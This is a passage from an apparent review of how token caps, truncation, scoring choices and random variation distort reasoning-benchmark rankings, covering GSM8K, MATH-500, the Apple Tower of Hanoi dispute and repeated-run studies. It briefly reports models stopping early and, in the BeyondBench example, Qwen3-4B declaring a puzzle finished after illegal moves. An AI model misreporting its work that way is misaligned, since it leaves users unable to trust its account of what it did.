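There is also a problem with the GSM8K results at 4,096 tokens, where the Llama models may have scored too low. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0% in the 2026 study but 84.1% in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also tested it zero-shot, with greedy decoding and the same cap. That paper reports 94.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, whereas its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 77.6% in the 2026 study. The Llama models almost never reached the cap, so the lower scores are probably due to the prompt or to the way the program read the answers. If Llama 3.3 70B can really get about 95%, GPT-OSS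 has no lead at 4,096 tokens, and the best-supported reversal in the study becomes a lead at small caps followed by a tie.

### Leaving out the unfinished answers

Unfinished answers cause these swaps, so an obvious remedy is to score only finished ones. Guedes de Souza and Panisson tried this in two ways.

One option was to score each model only on the questions it had finished. Model B in the invented example would then get 95% at both caps. But the finished questions are mostly the easy ones, so this inflates every model's score, especially that of the model that finishes the fewest. It also means the models are scored on different sets of questions.

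Results from *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about preferences, show that leaving out unfinished responses can give a model a higher score than it could have earned by finishing them. In one run, 185 of 8,640 responses hit the token limit and 7,211 were correct, which is 83.46% of all responses or 85.29% of the finished ones. The model could have reached 85.29% by finishing, since the score would have been 85.60% if every unfinished response had been correct. But the benchmark also puts its questions in groups of six and gives credit for a group only if all six answers are correct. That score was 34.86% over all groups and 38.73% over groups with no unfinished responses. Counting every unfinished response as correct would have raised the score over all groups only to 36.53%, because most of the incomplete groups already contained a wrong answer.

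The same bounds can also be used to compare models. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Model B's true score with enough tokens could be between 57% and 97%, and Model A's between 76% and 81%, so the test can't settle which is more capable. At 8,000 tokens, B has at least 93.1% and A has exactly 80%, so B is ahead whatever its few unfinished answers would have been.

The other control kept only the questions that all four models had finished. Everyone then takes the same test, and McNemar's test applies again. The drawback is that the wordiest model determines which questions remain. On GPQA at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B ran out of room on 59.7% of the questions, and only 71 of the 198 were left. GPT-OSS scored 85.9% on those 71, compared with 51.0% on the full set, so they were clearly the easy ones. It still beat Qwen3-32B, which scored 64.8%. On GSM8K, 1,264 questions remained and GPT-OSS again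 led, by 95.9% to 93.2%. (A caption in the paper says that Qwen3-32B ran out of room on 15% of GSM8K at this cap, which can't be right if all four models finished 96% of it.)

On MATH-500, however, the leader at 4,096 tokens depended on which questions were counted. GPT-OSS came first on the full set, with 71.0%, because it finished more often. On the questions that all four models finished, Qwen3-32B came first with 86.7%, though it was not in the top two on the full set. It is unclear how secure Qwen3-32B's lead is, because the paper gives neither the number of shared questions nor a statistical test for this comparison.

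Guedes de Souza and Panisson say that their key findings hold when they remove truncated responses. This control can't really test for a reversal, though, because they report it only at 4,096 tokens, and a reversal requires a different model to lead at a smaller cap. More fundamentally, the control removes the effect under study. The models had no information about the cap, so it could affect a response only by cutting it short, and any reversal it caused would have to come from truncation.

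Other studies keep unfinished answers in the main score. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of structured argument, reports the success rate among responses that contain an answer section as a diagnostic, not as its main score. That was sensible, since the two smallest Qwen3.5 models it tested hit the token limit on 99.2% and 82.6% of responses with thinking on. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, counted 17 responses as wrong because they used all 32,768 tokens without giving an answer.

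Scoring only the finished answers doesn't always bias the result much. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, raising the token limit for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B left its accuracy over readable answers about the same, so accuracy on the answers finished under the lower limit was a fair predictor of accuracy on the rest. It is likely to be a poor predictor on ordinary benchmarks, where harder questions take more reasoning.

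To avoid giving unfinished work an automatic zero, Sun and colleagues stopped each response 25 tokens before the limit, inserted a message that time was up, and let the model use the remaining tokens for its answer. The ranking still changed with the limit. With 4,096 tokens on MATH-500, the reasoning model Sky-T1 scored 87.6% and Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 81.0%. With 200 tokens and the best of three prompts for each model, Qwen2.5-32B led by 60.4% to 53.6%, because Sky-T1 hadn't got far enough to make a good guess.

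### Larger models and realistic caps

A cap of 4,096 tokens is low for a reasoning model, and Guedes de Souza and Panisson say they deliberately left out dedicated reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested higher limits in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. They gave six larger models 1,288 competition problems and allowed up to 256,000 tokens per response. They then calculated scores for smaller caps by marking every response longer than the cap as wrong. Because they applied each cap to the same responses, differences between runs can't affect the comparison.

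| Model | 2K cap | 8K cap | 32K cap | 256K cap | Average tokens at 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 7.8% | 38.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% | 18,099 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.1% | 73.8% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 4,844 |
| Hunyuan3 | 35.7% | 60.6% | 81.5% | 89.6% | 12,384 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 27.7% | 60.2% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 8,619 |
| GLM-Air | 10.6% | 49.6% | 86.1% | 89.0% | 12,125 |
| Step-Flash | 40.9% | 63.2% | 80.2% | 87.3% | 13,907 |

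Qwen-3.6-Plus came first with 256,000 tokens and last at every smaller cap, including 32,000, which many testers would consider generous. It led Gemini 3 Flash by only 0.8 points, or about ten questions, at 256,000 tokens, and was 11 points behind at 32,000. Step-Flash was last at 256,000 tokens but first at 2,000, where it was 33 points ahead of Qwen-3.6-Plus.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that models with shorter responses hold up better under a token limit. That fits Gemini 3 Flash but not Step-Flash, which had the second-longest average response of the six models. Average length alone can't predict a ranking. Step-Flash wrote about 4,500 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and over 31,000 on AIME, so it could still finish many easy problems under a tight limit.

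The ranking in the paper's headline comparison depends on the token limit. Zeng and colleagues train small models to write less, and one version of Qwen3-8B scored 62.7% on the same problems, against 54.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models averaged similar lengths, 1,476 and 1,586 tokens, but the small model had a cap of 8,192 tokens, while Zeng and colleagues prompted Gemini to think for at most 2,048. When they reran Gemini at 8K, it scored 88.0%, 25 points above the small model. They acknowledge this in an appendix and reasonably rest their case on cost, but they still claim in the abstract that their method can beat Gemini at a matched reasoning length.

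### Right with less room, wrong with more

A larger token cap does not always help. Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found 1,193 cases in which a model answered correctly at one cap and wrongly at a larger one, even though it finished both times. They call this overthinking, "a genuine reasoning failure", and say the extra tokens can derail a line of reasoning that began well.

Their design makes this explanation hard to believe. Suppose a model finishes its answer in 300 tokens with a cap of 512. If the cap rises to 4,096 and the prompt stays the same, the model cannot detect the change, so greedy decoding should produce the same 300 tokens. If the answer differs, something else must have changed between the two calls, unless the provider's software adjusts the reasoning to fit the cap without disclosing it.

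Small numerical differences are the most likely cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test of greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that varied the type and number of graphics processors and how many requests they handled together. For one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9% across set-ups at a common level of numerical precision, but barely varied at a higher one. A rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and everything after that token may then differ. In one case Verma records, processing a prompt together with seven copies of itself changed the response from the 58th token on.

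Guedes de Souza and Panisson sent their requests to commercial services, using three different ones for Llama 3.1 8B. That model accounts for 712 of the 1,193 cases. The two Llama models together account for 85%, which would be odd if the cause were too much reasoning, since they do the least of it. In Verma's sweep, which used a single system, raising the token limit hardly ever turned a right answer wrong.

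The total also overstates the problem. The paper describes the cases as separate questions, but it counts pairs of caps, so a question that a model got right at 256 tokens and wrong at the next four caps counts four times. The paper also leaves out wrong answers that became right, which random variation should produce about as often. The scores suggest that changes in the two directions roughly cancel. Between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B went from 68.7% to 67.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 76.3% to 77.6%.

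The remaining argument for overthinking is that different models rarely fail on the same questions. Of the questions on which at least one model had such a drop, only 6% to 14% had one in more than one model. Guedes de Souza and Panisson infer that each model overthinks in its own way, but independent random errors would also produce a low overlap.

### When longer reasoning does lower accuracy

There is better evidence that longer reasoning can make results worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of the reasoning itself. In some runs, they asked for more or less reasoning with phrases such as "think harder" and a number of tokens, or with the effort setting on OpenAI's models. In others, they drew five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

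In one of their tasks, the model reads that it has, say, an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probability, and must answer how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every question correctly with little or no reasoning, and 85% to 90% with long reasoning. With irrelevant computer code instead of probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80%. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. When asked to reason more, OpenAI's o3 held steady on the probability version and improved on the code version. In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

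The runs in which the testers asked for more reasoning are more convincing because the testers changed the length themselves, whereas a long response among five may be long because the model was already having trouble with the question. Gema and colleagues also built their tasks to bring out this failure. On standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, they found that accuracy stayed high as the reasoning got longer, which is another reason to doubt that overthinking explains the GSM8K cases above.

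Later studies agree that harm occurs but disagree about when. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) compares direct answers with four increasing lengths of reasoning. On questions that have no determinate answer, models recognised this 77.1% of the time when answering directly, 66.5% with the shortest reasoning and 62.1% with the longest. Most of the drop therefore occurred between direct answers and the shortest reasoning. On control questions that did have an answer, length made almost no difference. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) tests how well models infer what other people believe. It finds harm on complex tasks and no effect of effort on simpler ones. This seems to conflict with the results of Gema and colleagues, whose models failed at a task as simple as counting to two.

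Much of the other evidence is correlational. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones. Hard questions produce both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, so neither pattern shows that length caused the mistakes.

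A cap can also make long but harmless reasoning look like overthinking. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a score of 78.92% for Phi-4, an ordinary model that used about 380 tokens per answer, and 72.23% for Phi-4-reasoning, which used about 6,070. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning fell to 53.48%. A tester who saw only the capped score might blame long reasoning for a gap of about 25 points, though the gap was less than 7 points when Phi-4-reasoning could use more tokens.

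Effort settings raise the same difficulty. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.0% on AIME at low effort and 43.3% at maximum. However, the prompt included an instruction to use no more than 2,048 tokens of thinking, and several other models averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME, which suggests a hard cut-off. Higher effort may therefore have lowered the score by leaving more answers unfinished. Some answers were probably also misread, because the same model scored 22.1% on MMLU, slightly below guessing.

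*CaveBench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out physical causes from images, partly avoids this problem because its testers had an extra step for completing missing answers. On 200 six-part questions, raising the effort from low to high increased the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol stayed ahead, and its lead grew from 44 points to 66.

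## Did reasoning models fail Apple's puzzles or run out of room?

In June 2025, six Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models solved small versions of four puzzles but none of the large ones (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in how the models reason. Critics soon replied that the longest answers could not fit under the output cap. This became the best-known dispute over whether a score of zero means that a model can't solve a problem or can't fit the solution into its output.

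### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they could make each one harder by adding pieces without changing the rules, and because a program could check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty cell, by sliding or jumping forwards | (N + 1)² − 1 |
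| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | grows roughly in line with N |
| Blocks World | Restack N blocks into a given order | grows roughly in line with N |

Most of the tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but answers directly. Apple also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and each model answered every puzzle 25 times. Each answer had to list every move, such as [1, 0, 2] for moving disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

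On the smallest puzzles, the models did as well or better without thinking. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model scored zero on the largest. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* puts Claude's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi at under 80% with seven disks and almost zero with eight. DeepSeek-R1 still got 18.2% with eight disks but collapsed at nine.

Two further results suggested that difficulty alone didn't explain the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, and accuracy fell at about the same point as without it. The models also wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but then wrote less as the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. This drop was largest in o3-mini.

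### How long is the answer?

To move N disks, a solver moves the N − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes one move, so the totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2^N − 1.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a widely shared reply to the Apple paper, Lawsen (2025) used OpenAI's tokenizer and got 10 tokens per move. The last column below doubles the length of the move list because Apple's prompt asked the models to include the complete list in their reasoning as well as in the answer.

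| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2,540 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

At 10 tokens per move, a cap of 64,000 tokens has room for 6,400 moves. That is enough for the 12-disk solution if the model writes the list of moves once, but only for the 11-disk solution if it writes the list twice. The 13-disk solution doesn't fit even once, so models with that cap were certain to score zero on 13 or more disks. Claude and DeepSeek split text into tokens differently from OpenAI's models, but that hardly changes the conclusion. The 13-disk solution would fit only if each move took no more than about 7.8 tokens, and the 15-disk solution only if each took no more than about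 1.95.

At eight disks, however, the list of moves takes up only 4% of the cap, so a model could spend 250 tokens on each move and still finish. The cap therefore can't explain why Claude and R1 mostly failed there. The position of the errors also suggests that the cap wasn't the cause. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 50 of 255, roughly 500 tokens into the list.

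The revised version of the Apple paper drops the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The collapse stays where it was.

### A joke with two versions

Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dated the comment 10 June 2025 and at first listed Claude Opus, the Anthropic model that had written most of it, as lead author. The first version put the cap's effect at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. It got there by assuming that a model writes out the whole list so far after every move. For M moves, that takes

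10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5 × M × (M + 1) tokens

which is 20,160 tokens for six disks and 81,280 for seven. The match with Apple's results made the argument look strong, but models don't write that way. They go straight to the final list. According to Lawsen, the assumption came from a person who had read a draft, and the earlier text by Claude had made the more accurate assumption that length grows in proportion to the number of moves. The first version also gave the length of a move as 5 tokens while its formulas used 10.

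In the revised version, Lawsen corrects both mistakes and puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, conceding that the collapse "occurs well before these theoretical limits". Lawsen still attributes the failures to limits on length, but now argues that models *choose* to stop early, which is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

Many readers took the comment for serious research. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* presented it as a new paper co-written by a reasoning model, and RCR Wireless had to correct its article *Anthropic fires back*, which had attributed the comment to Anthropic. Lawsen then explained in an essay, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*, that it was a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes the admission that Lawsen had intended "obvious satire", and The Decoder reports that Lawsen described the paper as full of errors. The misunderstanding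 lasted for months, and in November Shin (2025) apologised for having presented the comment to a machine-learning journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had defended Apple's conclusions, dismissed the comment as "an error-ridden joke" (Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*). The first version's arithmetic was indeed full of errors. But the comment was right about whether the puzzle had a solution, regardless of Lawsen's intentions.

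### Impossible crossings and a misleading instruction

The boat in Apple's river puzzle had two seats when there were two or three pairs to carry across, and three seats when there were more. With three seats, no solution exists for six or more pairs. The first version of the Apple paper included such cases, and its scoring program marked every answer to them as a failure. The revised version stops at five pairs.

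Lawsen adds that models lost marks for correctly recognising that these puzzles had no solution, but quotes no response in which a model did so. The impossible cases can't explain the collapse either, because Claude had already failed with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude made its first mistake around move 4.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with the two-seat boat puzzles, the kind Claude had failed. It had the most trouble with five pairs and three seats, yet it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats. The researchers conclude that Apple's bad results on this puzzle came from the impossible cases. That can't explain Claude's failure with three pairs, because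 that case is solvable. A better explanation is that Gemini was better at this puzzle than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The success with 100 pairs is also less impressive than it sounds, because a boat with four seats allows a simple, repeatable solution. One pair stays in the boat and takes the others across one pair at a time. Every actor always has the right agent alongside, so the rule about rivals never restricts a move, and 100 pairs need only 197 crossings. A model that spots this pattern doesn't have to search for a solution. No such shortcut exists for five pairs and three seats. The result does show that Gemini could list about 200 moves without a mistake when each step was easy, so length alone can't explain its failure on an eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 255 moves.

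Lawsen also objected to the wording of the Blocks World prompt, which asks for the *minimum* sequence of moves although the scoring program accepts any valid one. A suitable algorithm can easily find a near-minimal sequence, but finding the true minimum is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly for all large cases. A model that followed the instruction could use its tokens on a harder problem than the one it had to solve. Nobody in this dispute reran the puzzle without the word "minimum", so the size of the effect is unknown. The Checker Jumping prompt contains the same instruction, but it does no harm there because every solution has N² + 2N moves. Checkers can't move backwards, so each red checker has to pass each blue one exactly once by a jump, which makes N² jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2N slides.

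### A program instead of a list

In a small experiment for the comment, Lawsen asked four models for a Lua function that would print the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although listing the moves themselves would take more than 300,000. Lawsen doesn't give the number of trials and says the budget didn't allow enough of them for proper statistics. Lawsen also calls the four the "same models" that Apple had tested, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in Apple's tests. The others were Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5.

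Even so, the result is easy to believe, because the function needs only a few lines and is taught in many programming courses. That also makes the result weak evidence of reasoning, since a model can recall the function without working out where any disk is. The original task required the model to track the disks through hundreds of moves. When the model writes a program instead, the computer that runs it does the tracking.

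Apple also ran an experiment that was nearly the reverse of Lawsen's, giving the model the algorithm in the prompt and asking it to carry out the steps. The two results are consistent, because the models could state the procedure but couldn't follow it step by step for 255 moves, just as many people know how to do long multiplication but would get a 50-digit example wrong.

Whether a model should be allowed to solve the puzzles by writing code depends on what the test is for. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reproduced some of Apple's results before writing the critique *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. According to The Decoder's summary, Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model by itself when ordinary chatbots come with a tool for running code. If the goal is just to get the puzzle solved, the model should be allowed to write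 a program. But doing so makes the test useless to a researcher who wants to know how reliably the model can follow a long procedure in its own text.

### Did the models give up?

A model can also fail by stopping on purpose, without running out of room or making a mistake. Lawsen's evidence for this is a response that someone posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." A scorer that requires every move would mark that answer wrong, even though the model may have known the rest.

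Chan thinks the models reasoned less on the hardest puzzles because they sensibly looked for an alternative to writing out thousands of error-prone moves. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the shorter reasoning to a limit on the models' ability to use more computation. Either explanation would produce shorter reasoning, so we can't tell from the token counts which is right.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues have better evidence from a Hanoi test in which they asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, giving it the new position after each response. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, and it again used fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles. Avoidance of long answers can't easily explain these results, because no single answer was long. They also had two copies of Gemini take turns, which worked worse. The copies began to struggle at four disks, and in most attempts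 they made legal moves back and forth without finishing.

Some of Apple's missing answers may still have come from models that stopped early. But a model that stops early leaves a correct, unfinished list of moves, whereas the typical failure Shojaee and colleagues describe is a wrong move well before the end. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a clear example from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answering without long reasoning. On a seven-disk puzzle, it made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with illegal moves until move 63, which is the number of moves needed for six disks rather than the 127 needed for seven, and its output then stated that the puzzle was finished.

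### How small mistakes add up

A sudden fall to zero looks as if some ability has given out, but small mistakes at a constant rate can produce nearly the same curve. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a Hanoi puzzle with probability

p^(2^N − 1)

If a model gets each move right with probability p = 0.995, its chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake is 53% for seven disks, 28% for eight, 8% for nine and less than 1% for ten. The chance falls because the list of moves gets longer, even though the model still averages one mistake in every 200 moves.

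The formula above predicts a steep drop in accuracy for any solver that makes occasional mistakes, whether or not it follows an algorithm. This undermines an inference that Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) draw in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, which contains the same formula. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They took this as a sign of brittle shortcuts because they expected the accuracy of a model that really follows an algorithm to decline gradually.

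Claude's score in the Apple study fell more steeply than a constant error rate per move would predict. A score of 80% with seven disks corresponds to a per-move accuracy of p = 0.998, which would give 64% with eight, but Claude solved almost none of the eight-disk puzzles. Either it made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle or it approached it differently. Shojaee and colleagues also report that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, even though the same simple procedure solves both.

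Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding to test whether random sampling caused its mistakes. It did slightly worse on Tower of Hanoi, where its accuracy at eight disks fell from 18.2% to zero. In Blocks World with four blocks, accuracy fell from 44.1% to zero. They conclude that sampling didn't cause the collapse, which seems right. But greedy decoding can itself harm reasoning models, and the failure with four blocks suggests that it did so here, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

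### Newer models, one move at a time

Apple was right that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure in a single response, even when the prompt included the procedure and they had most of their tokens left. The claim that this reveals a fundamental barrier to reasoning is much weaker, because later work got the same kind of model to solve far longer puzzles by presenting the task differently.

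Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping but no tools. Asking for a single move per call, from the current position, generally worked better than asking for one long answer. With o4-mini at low effort, the error rate on each Hanoi move was at most 8% for puzzles of up to 12 disks. That is far too high for the 4,095 moves in a row that 12 disks require, but low enough for a vote among several calls to remove nearly all the mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues, whose method Pushkin and Abbé build on, used such votes to solve a Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves without an error. Gemini could therefore fail at eight disks in short stages and still be competent at each move, because without votes a 1% error rate per move leaves only an 8% chance of completing all 255 moves.

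Checker Jumping was harder, mostly because the models copied the board incorrectly after choosing the right move. In the hardest positions, o4-mini tended to omit one red checker from a long row of them, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. On some moves, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so voting didn't help because the majority was wrong too. With 11 checkers of each colour, voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76%, but with 12 it raised it only from 0% to 16%. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these errors. If so, part of what looks like a limit on reasoning is a limit on copying long rows of the same letter.

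When the votes on a move disagree, their own remedy is to have the model write the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. They then count which move these longer answers give at the disputed step. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2, also at low effort, solved all the puzzles with 16 of each colour and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves.

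These successes don't refute Apple's scores, which came from single responses. They can also take far more tokens. For the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 used an estimated 43.5 million tokens per solution, about 680 times the cap in Apple's tests.

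## How much does a single attempt leave out?

Voting let o4-mini solve long puzzles because when one call got something wrong, other calls often got it right. Most benchmark scores, however, are based on a single attempt at each question, so they depend partly on luck and leave out questions the model missed but would have solved on another try.

### How far can luck move a score?

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving any AIME problem and takes one year's test of 30. On average it solves 15, but in a given run it may solve 12 or 19. The *standard error* is the typical distance between such a score and the model's long-run average. For a success rate p on n questions, it is

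√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 30, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the average, so this model could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. For a model that averages 50% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, it is still 2.2 points.

Those 9 points cover both luck in the choice of questions and luck in what the model writes. If the model really has an even chance on every problem, the same 30 problems will give a different score each time. But suppose it always solves half of all AIME problems and never solves the other half. Then every run on the same 30 gives the same score, and a tester might think the result was exact, although another 30 problems could contain 11 or 19 that it can solve. The standard error is 9 points in both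 cases. In general, if the model solves question i with probability pᵢ, then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The average on the right gives the variation between runs, and the variance gives the error from the choice of questions. Running the test again reduces only the variation between runs.

### The same test, 64 times

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, published the score of every run when they tested small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written reasoning. They gave each model the same questions 64 times, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a limit of about 32,000 tokens:

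| Model | Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill 7B | AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 54.4% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | GPQA Diamond | 34.3% | 40.3% | 48.0% |
| R1-Distill 7B | GPQA Diamond | 47.0% | 54.7% | 63.6% |

The 7B model is better by 23 points on AIME and 14 on GPQA, but the smaller model's best run beat the 7B model's worst run on both tests.

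Sun, Lin and colleagues also calculate that a tester needs 116 runs of the 7B model on AIME 2024 to be 90% confident that the average is within one point of its long-run value. That implies a standard deviation between runs (how far a run's score typically falls from the average) of about 6.5 points. The formula gives a total standard error of 9.1 points at this score. These errors add as squares, and 6.5² is about half of 9.1², so roughly half of the uncertainty came from variation between runs. The rest came from having only 30 problems, and more runs can't reduce it.

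A tester can make the score repeatable by fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random draws, but this doesn't make the score more accurate. When Sun, Lin and colleagues compared 16 fixed seeds, a small model matched or beat a larger one with some of them.

Averaging over 64 runs removed most of the luck, so the effect of small changes in the set-up could be measured. Repeating the 64-run test with nothing changed moved the averages by at most 1.4 points. Using another published version of the AIME problems, which described the diagrams differently, moved them by up to 3.9 points. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it changed the averages by less than 2 points, as did splitting the model across two graphics processors. The largest changes were on GPQA, where reordering the options or moving the correct answer usually shifted the score by more than 5 points.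 The models did best when the correct answer always came first, which is the default in some test software.

### Do published improvements survive a rerun?

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models of 1.5B and 7B parameters with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. For AIME, the 15-point figure probably refers to some wider measure of spread, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. In their main results, the same models have standard deviations of 3.2 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024, which is within that limit.

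Variation that large can easily hide a real improvement or look like one. Several groups had trained DeepSeek's 1.5B model further and reported better scores. One reported gains of 10 to 15 points for its Open-RS models on tests including AIME. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the models on the same system with ten seeds, the original averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9% to 31.3%, not a reliable difference. Another retrained model, DeepScaleR, did improve on the original, averaging 37.0%. But the standard deviations were 4.8 points for the original and 6.6 for DeepScaleR, so a tester who ran each model once would find no gain about one time in five.

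They also attribute differences in scores to hardware, because averages on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between five computer clusters. Chance alone would usually produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest of five ten-seed averages, so hardware may explain only part of the difference. Sampling temperature had a larger effect, of up to 15 points, and higher temperatures generally gave better peak scores.

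In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) also ran twelve mostly newer models repeatedly, 30 times each on six tasks of 50 to 109 questions. They compared four of the models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The best, o4-mini, beat the second best, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of paired runs. They also compared ten ways of prompting GPT-4.1 Nano, a non-reasoning model, and the best method beat the next best in only 77% of paired runs. Lowering the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs.

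Potatmitis and colleagues then broke down the variation in individual answers by source. In the comparison of models, the task, the model, the question and their combinations explained nearly three quarters of it. About 27% remained unexplained, and only 0.6% came from whole runs being better or worse than others. Chance therefore mostly affects single questions, and a longer test averages it out.

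Their ranking of the models is less reliable than their figures for variation. They took output caps of 200 to 800 tokens from older work and raised them for newer models where necessary, but don't say by how much. DeepSeek R1, the most expensive model, came last, as would happen if its cap was still too low.

Agents, which make many calls per task, also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, so a published improvement of two or three points may be luck. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), by contrast, the standard deviation over three runs was only 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, and the models ranked in the same order every time.

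The strength of the model explains some of this difference. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested an agent on finding the causes of software failures. The agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes with a weaker model, Luna, but stayed between 86.7% and 87.8% with a stronger one, Sol. The quantity p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p nears 0% or 100%, so the score of a model that solves nearly everything can't vary much between passes.

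### What would more tries add?

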